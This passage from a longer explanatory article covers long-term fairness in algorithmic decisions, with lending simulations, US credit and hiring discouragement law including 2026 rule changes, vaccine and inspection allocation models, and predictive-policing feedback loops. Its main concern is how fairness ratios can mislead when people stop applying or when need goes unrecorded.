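When the researchers changed the reason for leaving, the ranking of the rules changed too. Equal opportunity did better at preserving the groups' shares when people left because of the error rate it equalises. When qualified and unqualified people each responded to the errors that affected them, none of the four rules preserved the shares.

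Another run compared a decision-maker that always knew the score distributions with one that had to learn them from the remaining users. The second did worse because, as people left group A, it had fewer examples to learn from, so its error rate rose further and the disparity grew. This resembles the voice assistant case.

The researchers also trained classifiers on Adult, a standard dataset about real people, used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and split the population by sex, race or nationality. Adult has no record of anyone leaving, so they assumed that people left according to the same formula.

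### The forerunner

The retention formula builds on *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, a 2018 paper by Hashimoto, Srivastava, Namkoong and Liang. In that paper, users also leave when a model serves them badly, but all groups share the same model and there is no fairness criterion. Hashimoto and colleagues showed that minimising the average error can turn a small initial disadvantage into a large one. They proposed minimising the error of the worst-served group instead, which Zhang and colleagues note can keep every group in the system.

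In the example above, the decision-maker would then choose $x=0.5$, giving both groups an error rate of 15%. Group A would settle at 267 people instead of 194, and group B at 400 instead of 524. The shares would stay at 40% and 60%, though the total population would be smaller.

The method gives extra weight to the people for whom the model currently does worst, so the decision-maker doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. When Hashimoto and colleagues tried it on a text autocomplete task with human participants, it improved satisfaction among minority-group users. This is some evidence that accuracy matters to users in the way the researchers assume, but a short online task can't show how many would abandon a real product.

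### A lending simulation in which applicants opt out

*Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, by Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues, simulates borrowers who respond both to their own refusals and to the bank's decisions about people they know. Each applicant has ten neighbours in a social network, eight from the same group and two from the other, and can see whether the bank approved or refused each neighbour.

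An applicant whom the bank refuses leaves in any of three situations:

- The applicant would have repaid, and the bank has now refused them twice in a row.
- Among the applicant's neighbours, the bank refused a larger share of the applicant's own group than of the other group.
- The applicant would have defaulted, so the refusal was correct.

The last rule has nothing to do with perceived unfairness. Applicants whom the bank approves always stay, even if they default.

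The researchers compared four policies. The baseline only maximises accuracy, and the other three each add a fairness requirement, which is demographic parity, equal opportunity or long-term counterfactual fairness. Long-term counterfactual fairness requires that a person's chance of approval at some future step would be the same if they had belonged to the other group. It accounts for how earlier decisions change a person's finances, and hence their later chances.

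The table shows the results. Retention is the share of the original applicants who are still active, and the retention gap is the difference between the two groups' retention rates in percentage points. Long-term unfairness measures how far the groups' outcomes diverge as the effects of past decisions accumulate, with zero meaning perfectly fair.

| Measure | Policy | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
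|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention (%) | Baseline | 100 | 70.5 | 36.8 | 22.4 | 15.0 |
| | Demographic parity | 100 | 75.5 | 45.3 | 28.8 | 18.0 |
| | Equal opportunity | 100 | 79.1 | 50.8 | 33.1 | 22.4 |
| | Counterfactual | 100 | 79.8 | 52.6 | 36.0 | 24.2 |
| Retention gap (points) | Baseline | 0.0 | 26.6 | 22.0 | 17.6 | 14.0 |
| | Demographic parity | 0.0 | 9.4 | 7.4 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| | Equal opportunity | 0.0 | 4.2 | 1.2 | 6.6 | 3.6 |
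| | Counterfactual | 0.0 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Long-term unfairness | Baseline | 0.096 | 0.138 | 0.144 | 0.208 | 0.244 |
| | Demographic parity | 0.270 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.505 | 0.610 |
| | Equal opportunity | 0.134 | 0.191 | 0.185 | 0.259 | 0.329 |
| | Counterfactual | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.053 |

All three fairness rules kept more applicants than the baseline. The two groups are about equal in size, so the baseline's figures imply that only about 8% of the disadvantaged group was still applying at step 5, compared with 22% of the other group. Under each fairness rule, at least twice as many people from the disadvantaged group remained. In this simulation, reducing bias increased the group's demand. The fairness rules were four or five percentage points less accurate than the baseline at step 5.

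In the baseline, the disadvantaged group's retention rate falls from about 68% of the other group's at step 2 to about 36% at step 5. Measured in percentage points, the gap misleadingly narrows over the same steps, from 26.6 to 14.0, because hardly anyone is left in either group.

Demographic parity had the worst long-term unfairness, even though it kept more people than the baseline. It also reversed the retention gap, so the other group left faster.

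#### How departures hide unfairness

Dankloff and colleagues also ran each policy with nobody leaving, and found higher long-term unfairness under the baseline and under equal opportunity. The baseline looked fairer when applicants could leave because many of those it had treated badly were no longer counted, just as an approval rate rises when refused applicants drop out. The researchers call this survivorship bias. Unfairness under the baseline still rose from step to step, as the table shows, but by less than if everyone had stayed.

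The counterfactual policy scored almost the same whether or not people could leave, so its good result didn't depend on losing disadvantaged applicants. Demographic parity, by contrast, looked less fair from step 4 onwards when people could leave.

#### Limits of the simulation

This small workshop study follows 1,000 simulated applicants for five steps, and nobody new replaces those who leave. At this scale, the differences between the better policies are small. At step 5, the retention gap is 3.6 points (about 18 people) under equal opportunity and 1.6 points (about eight people) under the counterfactual policy.

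Some of the results follow from the set-up. At each step, the financial features of the advantaged group rise by 1.0 and those of the disadvantaged group by only 0.2, whatever the bank decides. The gap between the groups would therefore grow even if the bank lent to nobody.

The rule about neighbours is also very sensitive to chance, because each applicant sees only two people from the other group. If the bank refused exactly 30% of each group, independently of who knows whom, about half of the refused applicants would still see a higher refusal rate among their own group's neighbours by chance, and would leave. A fairness rule could prevent those departures only by making the bank refuse fewer people. Dankloff and colleagues plan to vary the size and make-up of the network and to test the model on real data.

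They also point out that borrowers who opt out may go to another lender. The bank would then lose customers and data, but the borrowers might be no worse off.

### Borrowers who expect a refusal

Surveys can reach people who never appear in a bank's records. In *Black and White* (2022), Robert Fairlie, Alicia Robb and David Robinson used the Kauffman Firm Survey, which followed nearly 5,000 US businesses founded in 2004. Owners were asked whether they had needed credit but not applied because they expected a refusal. The economists found that Black founders applied for loans less often than white founders, largely because they expected to be turned down. This was true even of founders with good credit histories.

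An approval rate doesn't measure how many people leave or never apply. Suppose 100 creditworthy founders in each group need a loan, 80 of the white founders and 50 of the Black founders apply, and the bank approves 90% of the applicants in each group. The benefit rates are equal, but 72 white founders get loans and only 45 Black founders do.

The survey shows lower demand among people who expect bad treatment. It can't show whether they were right to expect it, because we don't know how banks would have decided on the applications they didn't make. Some may have been responding to past discrimination, and others may have underestimated their chances. The survey also provides no evidence about the effects of fairness measures, since it doesn't compare lenders that use one with lenders that don't.

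Testing how banks treat people who enquire about loans could help settle whether such expectations are justified. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency responsible for the main law on credit discrimination, published a pilot study that did this with matched pairs of testers. Commenters on a later change to the agency's rules cited the study as evidence of discrimination or discouragement in small-business lending. The CFPB replied in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) by quoting the study's warning against generalising from it to the wider market or to particular lenders.

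### University applications after bans on affirmative action

Public universities in California and Texas provide a test of what happens when an institution withdraws a measure that favoured disadvantaged applicants. Affirmative action in admissions also raises acceptance rates for particular groups, although it isn't one of the statistical criteria. The two states ended it between 1996 and 1998, and admission rates for Black and Hispanic applicants at their most selective public universities then fell by 30% to 50%.

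In a 2005 paper, the economists David Card and Alan Krueger asked whether the bans also deterred applications from strong minority students who would probably have been admitted anyway. They used records of where students sent their scores on the SAT, a standard admissions test, as a stand-in for applications. They found no change in where highly qualified Black and Hispanic students in either state sent their scores after the bans.

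In *Affirmative Action, Mismatch, and Economic Mobility after California's Proposition 209* (2022), Zachary Bleemer concluded that the California ban had deterred thousands of qualified minority students from applying to any University of California campus. He linked the records of everyone who applied to the university between 1994 and 2002 to their later education and wages, and compared changes among underrepresented minority students with changes among other students.

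The two results may be compatible. The students in Card and Krueger's study had excellent records, so the ban had little effect on their chances. Students who met the university's requirements but had weaker records stood to lose much more, and had more reason not to apply. If those students didn't apply, the admission rate after the ban understates how much access minority students lost, because it leaves out many students the university would have refused.

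Here demand fell because a measure to help the group had ended. That fits the idea that people apply less when they expect worse treatment, and it suggests that such measures can support demand. Neither this case nor the survey of business founders shows a fairness measure driving applicants away, which the theorem of Zhang and colleagues predicts when a rule equalises the wrong quantity.

### Discouragement in US law

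US law has long recognised that a lender can discriminate without refusing anyone. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974, and the following year the Federal Reserve added a rule to protect people from discrimination before they apply. The rule, part of Regulation B, prohibited any statement to applicants or prospective applicants that would discourage a reasonable person from applying, on grounds such as sex or marital status. In 1977 the Federal Reserve extended it to race, religion and other characteristics.

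The act refers only to discrimination against "applicants", so it was unclear whether the rule went beyond the act. In 2024 a federal appeals court decided that it did not, in a case the CFPB had brought against Townstone, a Chicago mortgage lender.

#### Counting applications

Discouragement matters most in redlining cases, where a lender avoids neighbourhoods because of the race of the people who live there. Such a lender may have a high approval rate for Black applicants. If it gets only ten applications from Black neighbourhoods and approves nine, its approval rate there is 90%, even though the problem is how few people applied.

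Investigators therefore compare how many applications a lender and similar lenders receive from these neighbourhoods. In 2023 the Justice Department accused City National Bank of avoiding majority-Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods in Los Angeles County. It alleged that comparable lenders received more than six times as many applications from those areas. The bank agreed to settle for more than $31 million.

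This comparison treats the level of demand itself as evidence and, unlike a simple count, provides a benchmark. A small lender may get few applications from every area, but if its competitors get many from the same streets, a lack of interest in borrowing is unlikely to be the reason.

#### What changed in 2026

In April 2026 the CFPB issued a final rule that narrowed the ban on discouragement. A lender now violates the ban only if it directs a statement at applicants or prospective applicants and knows, or should know, that the statement would make a reasonable person expect to be denied or offered worse terms because of a protected characteristic. The rule defines a statement as spoken or written words or visual images.

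Some conduct remains clearly illegal, such as telling a retired person not to bother applying, or using interview scripts that put off a protected group. But the CFPB says that encouraging one group to apply cannot count as discouraging another. A lender may therefore aim its advertising at one group without breaking this rule, even if other people conclude that it doesn't want their business. The CFPB also permits lenders to express support for local police and to advise home buyers to check a neighbourhood's crime statistics.

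The National Consumer Law Center, which is helping to challenge the change in court, says the old protections stopped lenders from choosing not to open branches or advertise in Black communities (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). On its face, the new wording doesn't cover such choices, because a lender that opens no branch has made no statement in words or pictures.

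The same rule removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a lending practice could be illegal because it harmed a protected group without sufficient justification, even if the lender didn't intend to discriminate. The rule also barred for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes. Lenders had used these programmes to reach people their ordinary standards would exclude.

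The changes took effect on 21 July 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, the organisations that filed the first lawsuit against the changes in May didn't ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continued. The two sides will file written arguments until January 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second lawsuit on 29 October. Unless a court sets the changes aside, lenders have to follow only the narrower rule.

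The Fair Housing Act is a separate law, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that it allows claims based on discriminatory effects. The change to Regulation B therefore doesn't end such claims against mortgage lenders. It matters more for business loans and other credit outside housing.

#### The employee selection guidelines

Employment law has its own provision on missing applicants. In 1978 federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, best known for the four-fifths rule. If a group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a disproportionate effect on the group with the lower rate.

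Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can still count if the employer's actions "have discouraged applicants disproportionately on grounds of race, sex, or ethnic group". Suppose an employer hires 50 of 100 male applicants and 9 of 20 female applicants. The women's rate is 45%, nine tenths of the men's, so the employer passes the four-fifths test. But if its advertisements discouraged women from applying by making clear that it preferred men, an agency can take the small number of female applicants into account.

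Suppose instead that the employer starts actively recruiting women and hires 34 of the 100 who apply. That is almost four times as many women as before, but their selection rate has fallen to 34%, so the employer now fails the test. The guidelines also say that a large difference in selection rates may not be adverse impact if special recruitment has made the pool of applicants unusual. Without this exception, an employer could improve its figures by recruiting fewer women.

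The guidelines' future is now in doubt. In a legal opinion of 9 June 2026, the Justice Department concluded that they were unlawful and unconstitutional because they encouraged employers to take race into account. The US Office of Personnel Management then removed references to them from the federal government's personnel regulations, according to its announcement.

The opinion didn't repeal the guidelines. The legal news site Mondaq noted that they remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law on job discrimination, plans to rescind them. The law firm Ogletree notes that the commission's published agenda is a statement of intent and doesn't change the law. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines,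 apparently these.

Rescinding the 1978 guidelines would remove the instruction for agencies to look for discouraged applicants when selection rates seem acceptable. It would not abolish claims of adverse impact in employment, which the Supreme Court recognised in 1971.

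## Epidemic control and incident response, where less demand is usually better

In epidemic control, a health agency has usually succeeded if infections fall, so a fall in the worst-served group's demand is a good way to close a gap. But the gap also closes if need rises in the best-served group, and recorded need can fall while real need stays the same.

### Vaccinating people in a network

Atwood, Srinivasan and colleagues (2019), in *Fair treatment allocations in social networks*, simulated an agency that hands out vaccines one at a time while a disease spreads. The population is a contact network, in which links join people who meet each other. Each person is susceptible, infected or recovered. In each round, a susceptible person with $k$ infected contacts catches the disease with probability

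$$p=1-(1-\tau)^k,$$

where $\tau$ is the chance of catching it from a single infected contact. If $\tau$ is 0.5, the risk is 50% with one infected contact, 75% with two and 87.5% with three. Infected people recover with a fixed probability $\rho$ per round, and people who have recovered are immune. A vaccine moves a susceptible person straight to the recovered state and has no effect on anyone else.

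The agency can see everyone's health and contacts, which Atwood and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. They measure each person's burden by the expected number of sick days.

A vaccine also protects the recipient's contacts, so the number of doses a group receives is a poor measure of how much it benefits. In the simplest network, the first infected person stands between two close-knit communities of different sizes. If the agency has only one dose, it prevents the most illness by blocking the path to the larger community, which leaves the smaller one exposed.

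The next network is a chain of 11 people, each in contact only with the people on either side. The chance of transmission is 0.75, infected people recover after one round, and there is one dose of vaccine. The first case is equally likely to be anyone. Without the vaccine, the person in the middle can expect the most sick days and the people at the ends the fewest. Giving the dose to a random person leaves this pattern in place.

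If the agency has to vaccinate before anyone is ill, it keeps average illness lowest by choosing the person in the middle. Atwood and colleagues found that no lottery for choosing whom to vaccinate, whatever its odds, could give all 11 people the same expected burden. Equal opportunity is easier to satisfy in this respect, because a lender can always equalise approval rates by making some decisions at random.

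If the agency can wait for the first case, it can equalise the burden by letting whom it vaccinates depend on who is ill. This leads to more illness on average than vaccinating the patient's neighbour on the side with more people, which is the policy that minimises average illness. But nobody is worse off under the equalising policy than when the agency picks recipients at random.

Atwood and colleagues then used a well-known record of friendships among the 34 members of a karate club, with transmission and recovery probabilities of 0.5 and one vaccine per round. Without vaccines, the club's total sick days over 20 rounds averaged 58.0. Vaccinating the best-connected members first cut this to between 25.2 and 25.6, depending on how the researchers measured connectedness.

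Vaccination lowered everyone's risk but changed who was ill the most. Without vaccines, it was the best-connected members. With vaccines, members with a middling number of connections had the most sick days, because they were more exposed than people on the edge of the club and came later in the vaccine queue than people at its centre. The same thing happened in an artificial network of 100 people.

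The club also splits into two communities, and one of them had slightly less illness on average even without vaccines. Giving both communities the same number of doses per person would therefore not guarantee equal health.

### Fewest infections or equal treatment

The conflict between preventing the most illness and treating communities equally is older than this simulation. Keeling and Shattock (2012), in *Optimal but unequitable prophylactic distribution of vaccine*, worked out how to divide a limited stockpile between communities before an epidemic arrives. If a community has $N$ people and $V$ of them are vaccinated, the eventual number of cases $Z$ satisfies

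$$Z=(N-V)\left(1-e^{-R_0Z/N}\right).$$

The first factor is the number of unvaccinated people, and the second is each one's chance of catching the disease. An epidemic can't take off once the vaccinated share reaches $1-1/R_0$, where $R_0$ is the number of people a patient would infect if everyone were susceptible.

Keeling and Shattock considered communities of 100,000 and 200,000 people that have no contact with each other. The table applies their formula with an $R_0$ of 2, so each community needs to vaccinate half its people to prevent an epidemic.

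| Doses | Who gets them | Cases in the smaller community | Cases in the larger community | Total cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | 80,000 | 159,000 | 239,000 |
| 50,000 | Smaller community only | 0 | 159,000 | 159,000 |
| 50,000 | The same share of each | 56,000 | 113,000 | 169,000 |
| 100,000 | Larger community only | 80,000 | 0 | 80,000 |
| 100,000 | The same share of each | 30,000 | 61,000 | 91,000 |

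With 50,000 doses, the agency minimises cases by giving them all to the smaller community, where they are enough to stop the epidemic. With 100,000 doses, it can protect the larger community instead, and the smaller one goes from full protection to none. In both cases, equal coverage leads to at least 10,000 more infections.

Keeling and Shattock expected most people to find such all-or-nothing policies unacceptable. They found that the conflict eases in more realistic models. As people mix more between the communities, the best policy switches from covering the smaller community to covering the larger one, and then to covering both equally. When some people are at greater risk of serious illness, it is best to divide a small stockpile equally between the high-risk people in the two communities.

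Equal treatment can even be the more effective policy. *Non-selective distribution of infectious disease prevention may outperform risk-based targeting* proves that an agency should favour people at high risk of infection only if the preventive treatment works well enough. Using data on men who have sex with men in 58 countries, the paper finds that offering HIV-prevention drugs regardless of individual risk often prevents more infections than targeting does. Targeting is difficult partly because risk is hard to estimate, especially where a disease carries stigma.

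### Vaccinations per new infection

Later researchers kept the network simulation but replaced sick days with a ratio. Yu, Qin and colleagues, in *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems*, compare the two communities by

$$\frac{\text{total vaccinations given}}{\text{total new infections}+1}.$$

Xu and colleagues use the same ratio without the added 1.

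This ratio reflects the reasonable idea that a community with twice as much disease should get twice as many doses. But in lending, the denominator includes the qualified applicants who are approved. Here, it counts infected people, whom the agency failed to protect, while vaccines help only people who are not infected. Under the original rules, immunity is permanent, so someone protected by a vaccine can never appear in the denominator.

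A successful vaccination raises the ratio of doses to infections in two ways, by adding a dose to the numerator and by removing one or more infections from the denominator. A community where vaccines work well therefore looks as though it has received more than its fair share of doses.

Suppose communities A and B have 100 people each, and each community gets 20 doses. A has 10 infections and B has 20, so B is the disadvantaged group. The agency can change the number of infections without changing the number of doses, for example by giving the doses to people with more or fewer contacts.

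| | Infections in A | Infections in B | Vaccinations per infection in A | Vaccinations per infection in B | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 20 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B's doses go to better-connected people | 10 | 10 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| A's doses go to worse-connected people | 20 | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| A's doses go to better-connected people | 5 | 20 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

Halving infections in B removes the bias. Doubling infections in A also removes it but helps nobody. Of the four ways to close a gap described earlier, this is the one that raises the better-served group's demand. Halving infections in A triples the bias, even though nobody in B is worse off.

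The agency's reward for keeping people healthy may prevent the worst of this, since the agency would double infections in A only if the penalty for bias outweighed the lost reward. But the ratio alone is no reason to prefer the second row of the table to the third.

The ratio has some further oddities:

- If a community has no infections, the version used by Xu and colleagues is undefined. In the example from Keeling and Shattock's model, that is the result for the smaller community when 50,000 doses protect it completely.
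- Adding 1 to the denominator avoids division by zero, but it makes the ratio very sensitive when infections are rare. A community with 10 doses and no infections has a ratio of 10, and a single infection cuts it to 5.
- Useless doses count. In the simulation of Yu and colleagues, the agency can vaccinate the same person any number of times and can vaccinate people who are already infected or immune. These doses protect nobody, but they raise the community's ratio.
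- If the agency vaccinates nobody in either community, both ratios are zero and so is the bias.

In the version of the simulation that Xu and colleagues describe, vaccinating infected people does not help them and slightly harms them. An infected person normally has a 0.5% chance of recovering in each round, but has no chance of recovering in a round when they get a vaccine.

Another measure of the benefit is the share of expected infections that the vaccines prevented. *Effectiveness and equity of vaccination strategies against Rift Valley fever* uses this measure for a livestock disease that also infects people, on four islands in the Comoros archipelago. With a vaccination rate of 5% and no tags to mark vaccinated animals, a plan designed to be fairer prevented an estimated 9% of infections on Grande Comore, 20% on Mohéli, 21% on Anjouan and 46% on Mayotte. The plan reduced the imbalance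 between the islands, but the shares were still far from equal. The estimates are uncertain, with a range of 14% to 84% for Mayotte.

In this measure, a prevented infection counts as supply, and it stays in the denominator because it would have happened without the vaccine. Suppose that without vaccines, community A would have had 20 infections and community B would have had 40. At the starting point in the table, the vaccines prevented half the infections in each community, so there is no bias. If infections in A then rise to 20, the vaccines have prevented none there and half in B. The measure therefore shows a large gap at the point where vaccinations per infection are equal. Its drawback is that it requires an estimate of how many infections there would have been without the vaccines.

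### Sending inspectors to sites

Like the lending simulation described earlier, the attention-allocation simulation comes from the 2020 paper by D'Amour and colleagues. An agency divides a fixed number of inspectors among several sites. Each inspector can discover one incident, so if $a$ inspectors visit a site with $y$ incidents, they discover the smaller of $a$ and $y$. The number of incidents at each site varies randomly around that site's rate. In the version used by Yu and colleagues, a site's rate falls by 0.1 for every inspector it receives and rises by 0.1 if it receives none.

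A site's benefit rate is the total number of incidents discovered over time divided by the total number that happened. (Yu and colleagues again add 1 to the denominator, which the example below leaves out.) This ratio makes more sense than the one for vaccines because every discovered incident is also counted in the denominator. But inspectors still affect both numbers, because their visits uncover some incidents now and prevent others later.

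The original settings that Xu and colleagues list have six inspectors and five sites, whose rates start at 8, 6, 4, 3 and 1.5. Suppose the agency sends three inspectors to site 1, two to site 2 and one to site 3 in the first round, then two to site 1 and one to each of the others in the second. The incident counts below are invented, but the changes in the rates follow the rules.

| Site | Rate in round 1 | Discovered in round 1 | Rate in round 2 | Discovered in round 2 | Rate in round 3 | Discovered over both rounds |
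|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 3 of 8 | 7.7 | 2 of 7 | 7.5 | 5/15 = 0.33 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 2 of 6 | 5.8 | 1 of 6 | 5.7 | 3/12 = 0.25 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 1 of 4 | 3.9 | 1 of 4 | 3.8 | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 0 of 3 | 3.1 | 1 of 3 | 3.0 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0 of 2 | 1.6 | 1 of 1 | 1.5 | 1/3 = 0.33 |

The bias is 0.38 after the first round and 0.17 after the second. The expected number of incidents across all sites falls from 22.5 to 22.1 and then to 21.5. It falls faster in the second round because every site gets a visit. With these settings, spreading the inspectors out both reduces bias and prevents more incidents.

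#### When incidents get out of control

Six inspectors reduce the total rate by 0.6 wherever they go, and each unvisited site adds 0.1. With five sites, the total falls even if all six inspectors go to one site. With ten sites, it falls by 0.2 if they visit six different sites but rises by 0.3 if they all go to the same one.

This probably explains what happened when Yu and colleagues increased the number of sites from five to ten. A simple rule that sends each inspector wherever an incident seems most likely tended to concentrate inspectors on one site at a time, and the average incident rate rose out of control. Policies trained by trial and error kept the rate down. Yet the simple rule had less bias than two of the trained policies, including one whose reward penalized unfairness. Incidents were far more common under the simple rule, but the share of incidents it discovered differed less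 between sites.

Xu and colleagues made the problem harder in another way, using 30 inspectors and five sites whose incident rates rise much faster than they fall. The busiest site starts with 30 incidents per round. Its rate rises by 0.08 in a round without a visit and falls by 0.004 per inspector. The quietest site starts with 12.5, and its rate rises by 2 in a round without a visit and falls by 0.04 per inspector. Undoing one round of neglect therefore takes 20 inspector visits at the busiest site and 50 at the quietest.

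An agency that only wants to reduce missed incidents has good reason to favour the quietest site, where each visit prevents the most. To find the same share of incidents at every site, it would have to send inspectors roughly in proportion to the incidents, about eight to the busiest site and three or four to the quietest.

Neglecting the quietest site would also narrow the gap. Six inspectors normally go there and discover about 48% of its incidents. If the agency sends nobody for one round, it discovers none, and the site's incident rate rises to 14.5. When the six inspectors return, they discover only about 41%. The site's benefit rate falls at first because supply has dropped, and stays lower afterwards because demand has risen. When Xu and colleagues trained a policy to reduce bias in this simulation, incidents became more common at the best-served site, as described earlier.

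### Measuring health as well as vaccinations

Hu, Lear and Zhang (2024) argue in *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* that equal treatment in each period and equal conditions in the long run are separate goals. In their epidemic simulation, short-term fairness is the gap between two communities in vaccinations per new infection over recent rounds, with 1 added to each denominator. Long-term fairness is the distance between the two communities' states of health. The paper also reports the uninfected share of the whole population.

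They describe the first measure as a form of equal opportunity, "the vaccination ratio among newly infected individuals". That phrase describes the share of newly infected people who got a vaccine, but the formula counts doses given to anyone in the community.

Hu and colleagues compared four policies. One vaccinated whoever had the most infected contacts, and another was trained by trial and error to keep as many people healthy as possible. A third used the training method of Yu and colleagues, which discourages increases in the vaccination gap. In the fourth, their own, when the choice between people from the two communities is nearly a tie, the vaccine goes to the person who would narrow the vaccination gap. Its training also accounts for the difference in health.

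Across 200 test runs, the policy trained with Yu and colleagues' method had the smallest vaccination gap but also the smallest share of healthy people. Vaccinating whoever had the most infected contacts kept the most people healthy but was the least fair. Hu and colleagues' own method produced the smallest difference in health between the communities and a much smaller vaccination gap than the two policies that ignored fairness.

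This is direct evidence that a policy can do very well on vaccinations per infection while doing badly at controlling the disease. But in Yu and colleagues' own tests, their method left more people healthy and produced less bias than policies without a fairness requirement. Yu and colleagues started the epidemic by infecting the best-connected person and let the disease spread for a round before vaccination began, while Hu and colleagues infected people at random. Each team also found that its own method compared well, so some of the disagreement may come from how carefully each one tuned its rivals' methods.

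Hu and colleagues found a similar split when they simulated inspections. They defined short-term fairness as sending the same number of inspectors to every site, and long-term fairness as having similar incident rates everywhere. Yu and colleagues' method came closest to equal numbers of inspectors, but it was among the worst at equalising incident rates and at discovering incidents.

The difference in health is a better measure of what people care about than doses per infection, but because it is only a gap, it would be zero if everyone in both communities were ill. Hu and colleagues can detect that outcome because they also report the share of people who are not infected.

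### Need that nobody records

These simulations give the agency information that a real one would lack. In Hu and colleagues' inspection problem, for example, the policy receives the number of incidents at each site, including those the inspectors missed. A real inspectorate might know only about the incidents its inspectors discovered. If it counted only those as demand, supply and demand would be identical, every site where inspectors discovered an incident would have a benefit rate of exactly 1, and the measured bias would be zero.

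*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies what happens when police decide where to patrol based on the crimes they have already discovered. In the paper's model, the chance that an officer goes to a district is proportional to the district's recorded crimes, and every new discovery adds to the record.

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, and officers discover a crime on half their visits to either one. By chance or because of past practice, district A has 60 crimes on record and district B has 40. If patrols are assigned in proportion to recorded crime, about 60 of the next 100 go to A and discover 30 crimes, and about 40 go to B and discover 20. A now has 90 recorded crimes and B has 60, so A's share is still 60%. The new data seem to confirm that A has more crime, but they mostly reflect where the officers went.

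If the districts' true crime rates differ, the error can keep growing. Suppose officers discover a crime on 60% of visits to A and 50% of visits to B. Patrols allocated in proportion to crime would be split about 55 to 45. But in the model, A's share keeps rising towards 100%, and recorded crime in B falls to almost nothing, even though the actual amount of crime there hasn't changed.

Ensign and colleagues propose giving less weight to discoveries in districts that officers visit often. With two districts, the system can record each discovery in A with a probability equal to B's share of patrols, and each discovery in B with a probability equal to A's share. In the example with equal crime, the system would record 40% of the 30 discoveries in A and 60% of the 20 in B, which is 12 in each. They also found that crimes reported by residents weaken the feedback but don't remove it.

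When she and colleagues used their simulation tool to study predictive policing, they reached the related conclusion that discovering more of the crime outside hot spots, the areas with the most recorded crime, was important for long-term fairness. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which simulates policing in Baltimore, recommends that authorities and local people use simulations to work through such questions together.

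*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost and treated the prediction as a measure of need. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The researchers calculated that correcting this would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

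In this case, low past spending made need look low, which justified giving less help later. Checking the accuracy of the algorithm's cost predictions would not have revealed the problem, because they were about equally accurate for both groups.

Cutting services can also raise a benefit rate. Suppose 100 people in a district have a disease. A clinic diagnoses 80 of them and treats 60, so it treats 75% of recorded cases and 60% of real ones. The clinic then cuts its opening hours, diagnoses only 50 people and treats 45. It now treats 90% of recorded cases but only 45% of real ones. Recorded demand has fallen from 80 to 50, which looks like progress, although just as many people are ill. Testing a random sample of residents, chosen without relying on the clinic's records, would show whether the disease had become less common.

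## Training a policy on cumulative supply and demand

Several of the policies in the vaccination and inspection simulations came from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a policy by trial and error. At each step, the program observes the state of a simulated world, such as an applicant's group and credit score, and takes an action, such as approving the loan. The simulation then returns a reward, such as the change in the bank's cash, and moves to a new state. Over many thousands of steps, the program becomes more likely to take the actions that led to higher rewards.

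The policy is trained to maximise total reward over time, so it can accept a loss now for a larger gain later. Programs usually discount later rewards, multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below one. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

Xu and colleagues added two signals for each group to this set-up. Along with the reward, the simulation returns the group's supply and demand at that step. In lending under equal opportunity, the demand signal is 1 if the applicant would repay, and the supply signal is 1 if the applicant would repay and the bank approves the loan. For a policy $\pi$, the group's cumulative supply and demand are the expected discounted totals

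$$S_g(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t S_{g,t}\Bigr],\qquad D_g(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t D_{g,t}\Bigr].$$

The long-term benefit rate is $z_g=S_g/D_g$, and the bias $b$ is the difference between the highest and lowest rates. With only one round, this is the ordinary static criterion.

Ideally, the program would maximise reward while keeping the bias below a fixed limit. Xu and colleagues instead subtract a penalty for bias from the total reward $R$ and maximise

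$$J(\pi)=R(\pi)-\alpha\,b(\pi)^2,$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much the bias matters. A larger $\alpha$ generally means less bias, but it doesn't guarantee that the bias stays below any particular limit.

### Adding up before dividing

Another way to extend a fairness ratio over time is to calculate the gap between groups in each round and then add up the gaps. Xu and colleagues use an example with two groups of loan applicants, blue and red, to show how the results can differ.

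| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Both rounds together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue applicants approved | 0 of 1 | 100 of 100 | 100/101 = 0.99 |
| Red applicants approved | 0 of 100 | 1 of 1 | 1/101 = 0.01 |
| Gap | 0 | 0 | 99/101 = 0.98 |

The bank treats both groups alike in each round, so the sum of the gaps is zero. But over the two rounds it approves nearly every blue applicant and refuses nearly every red one.

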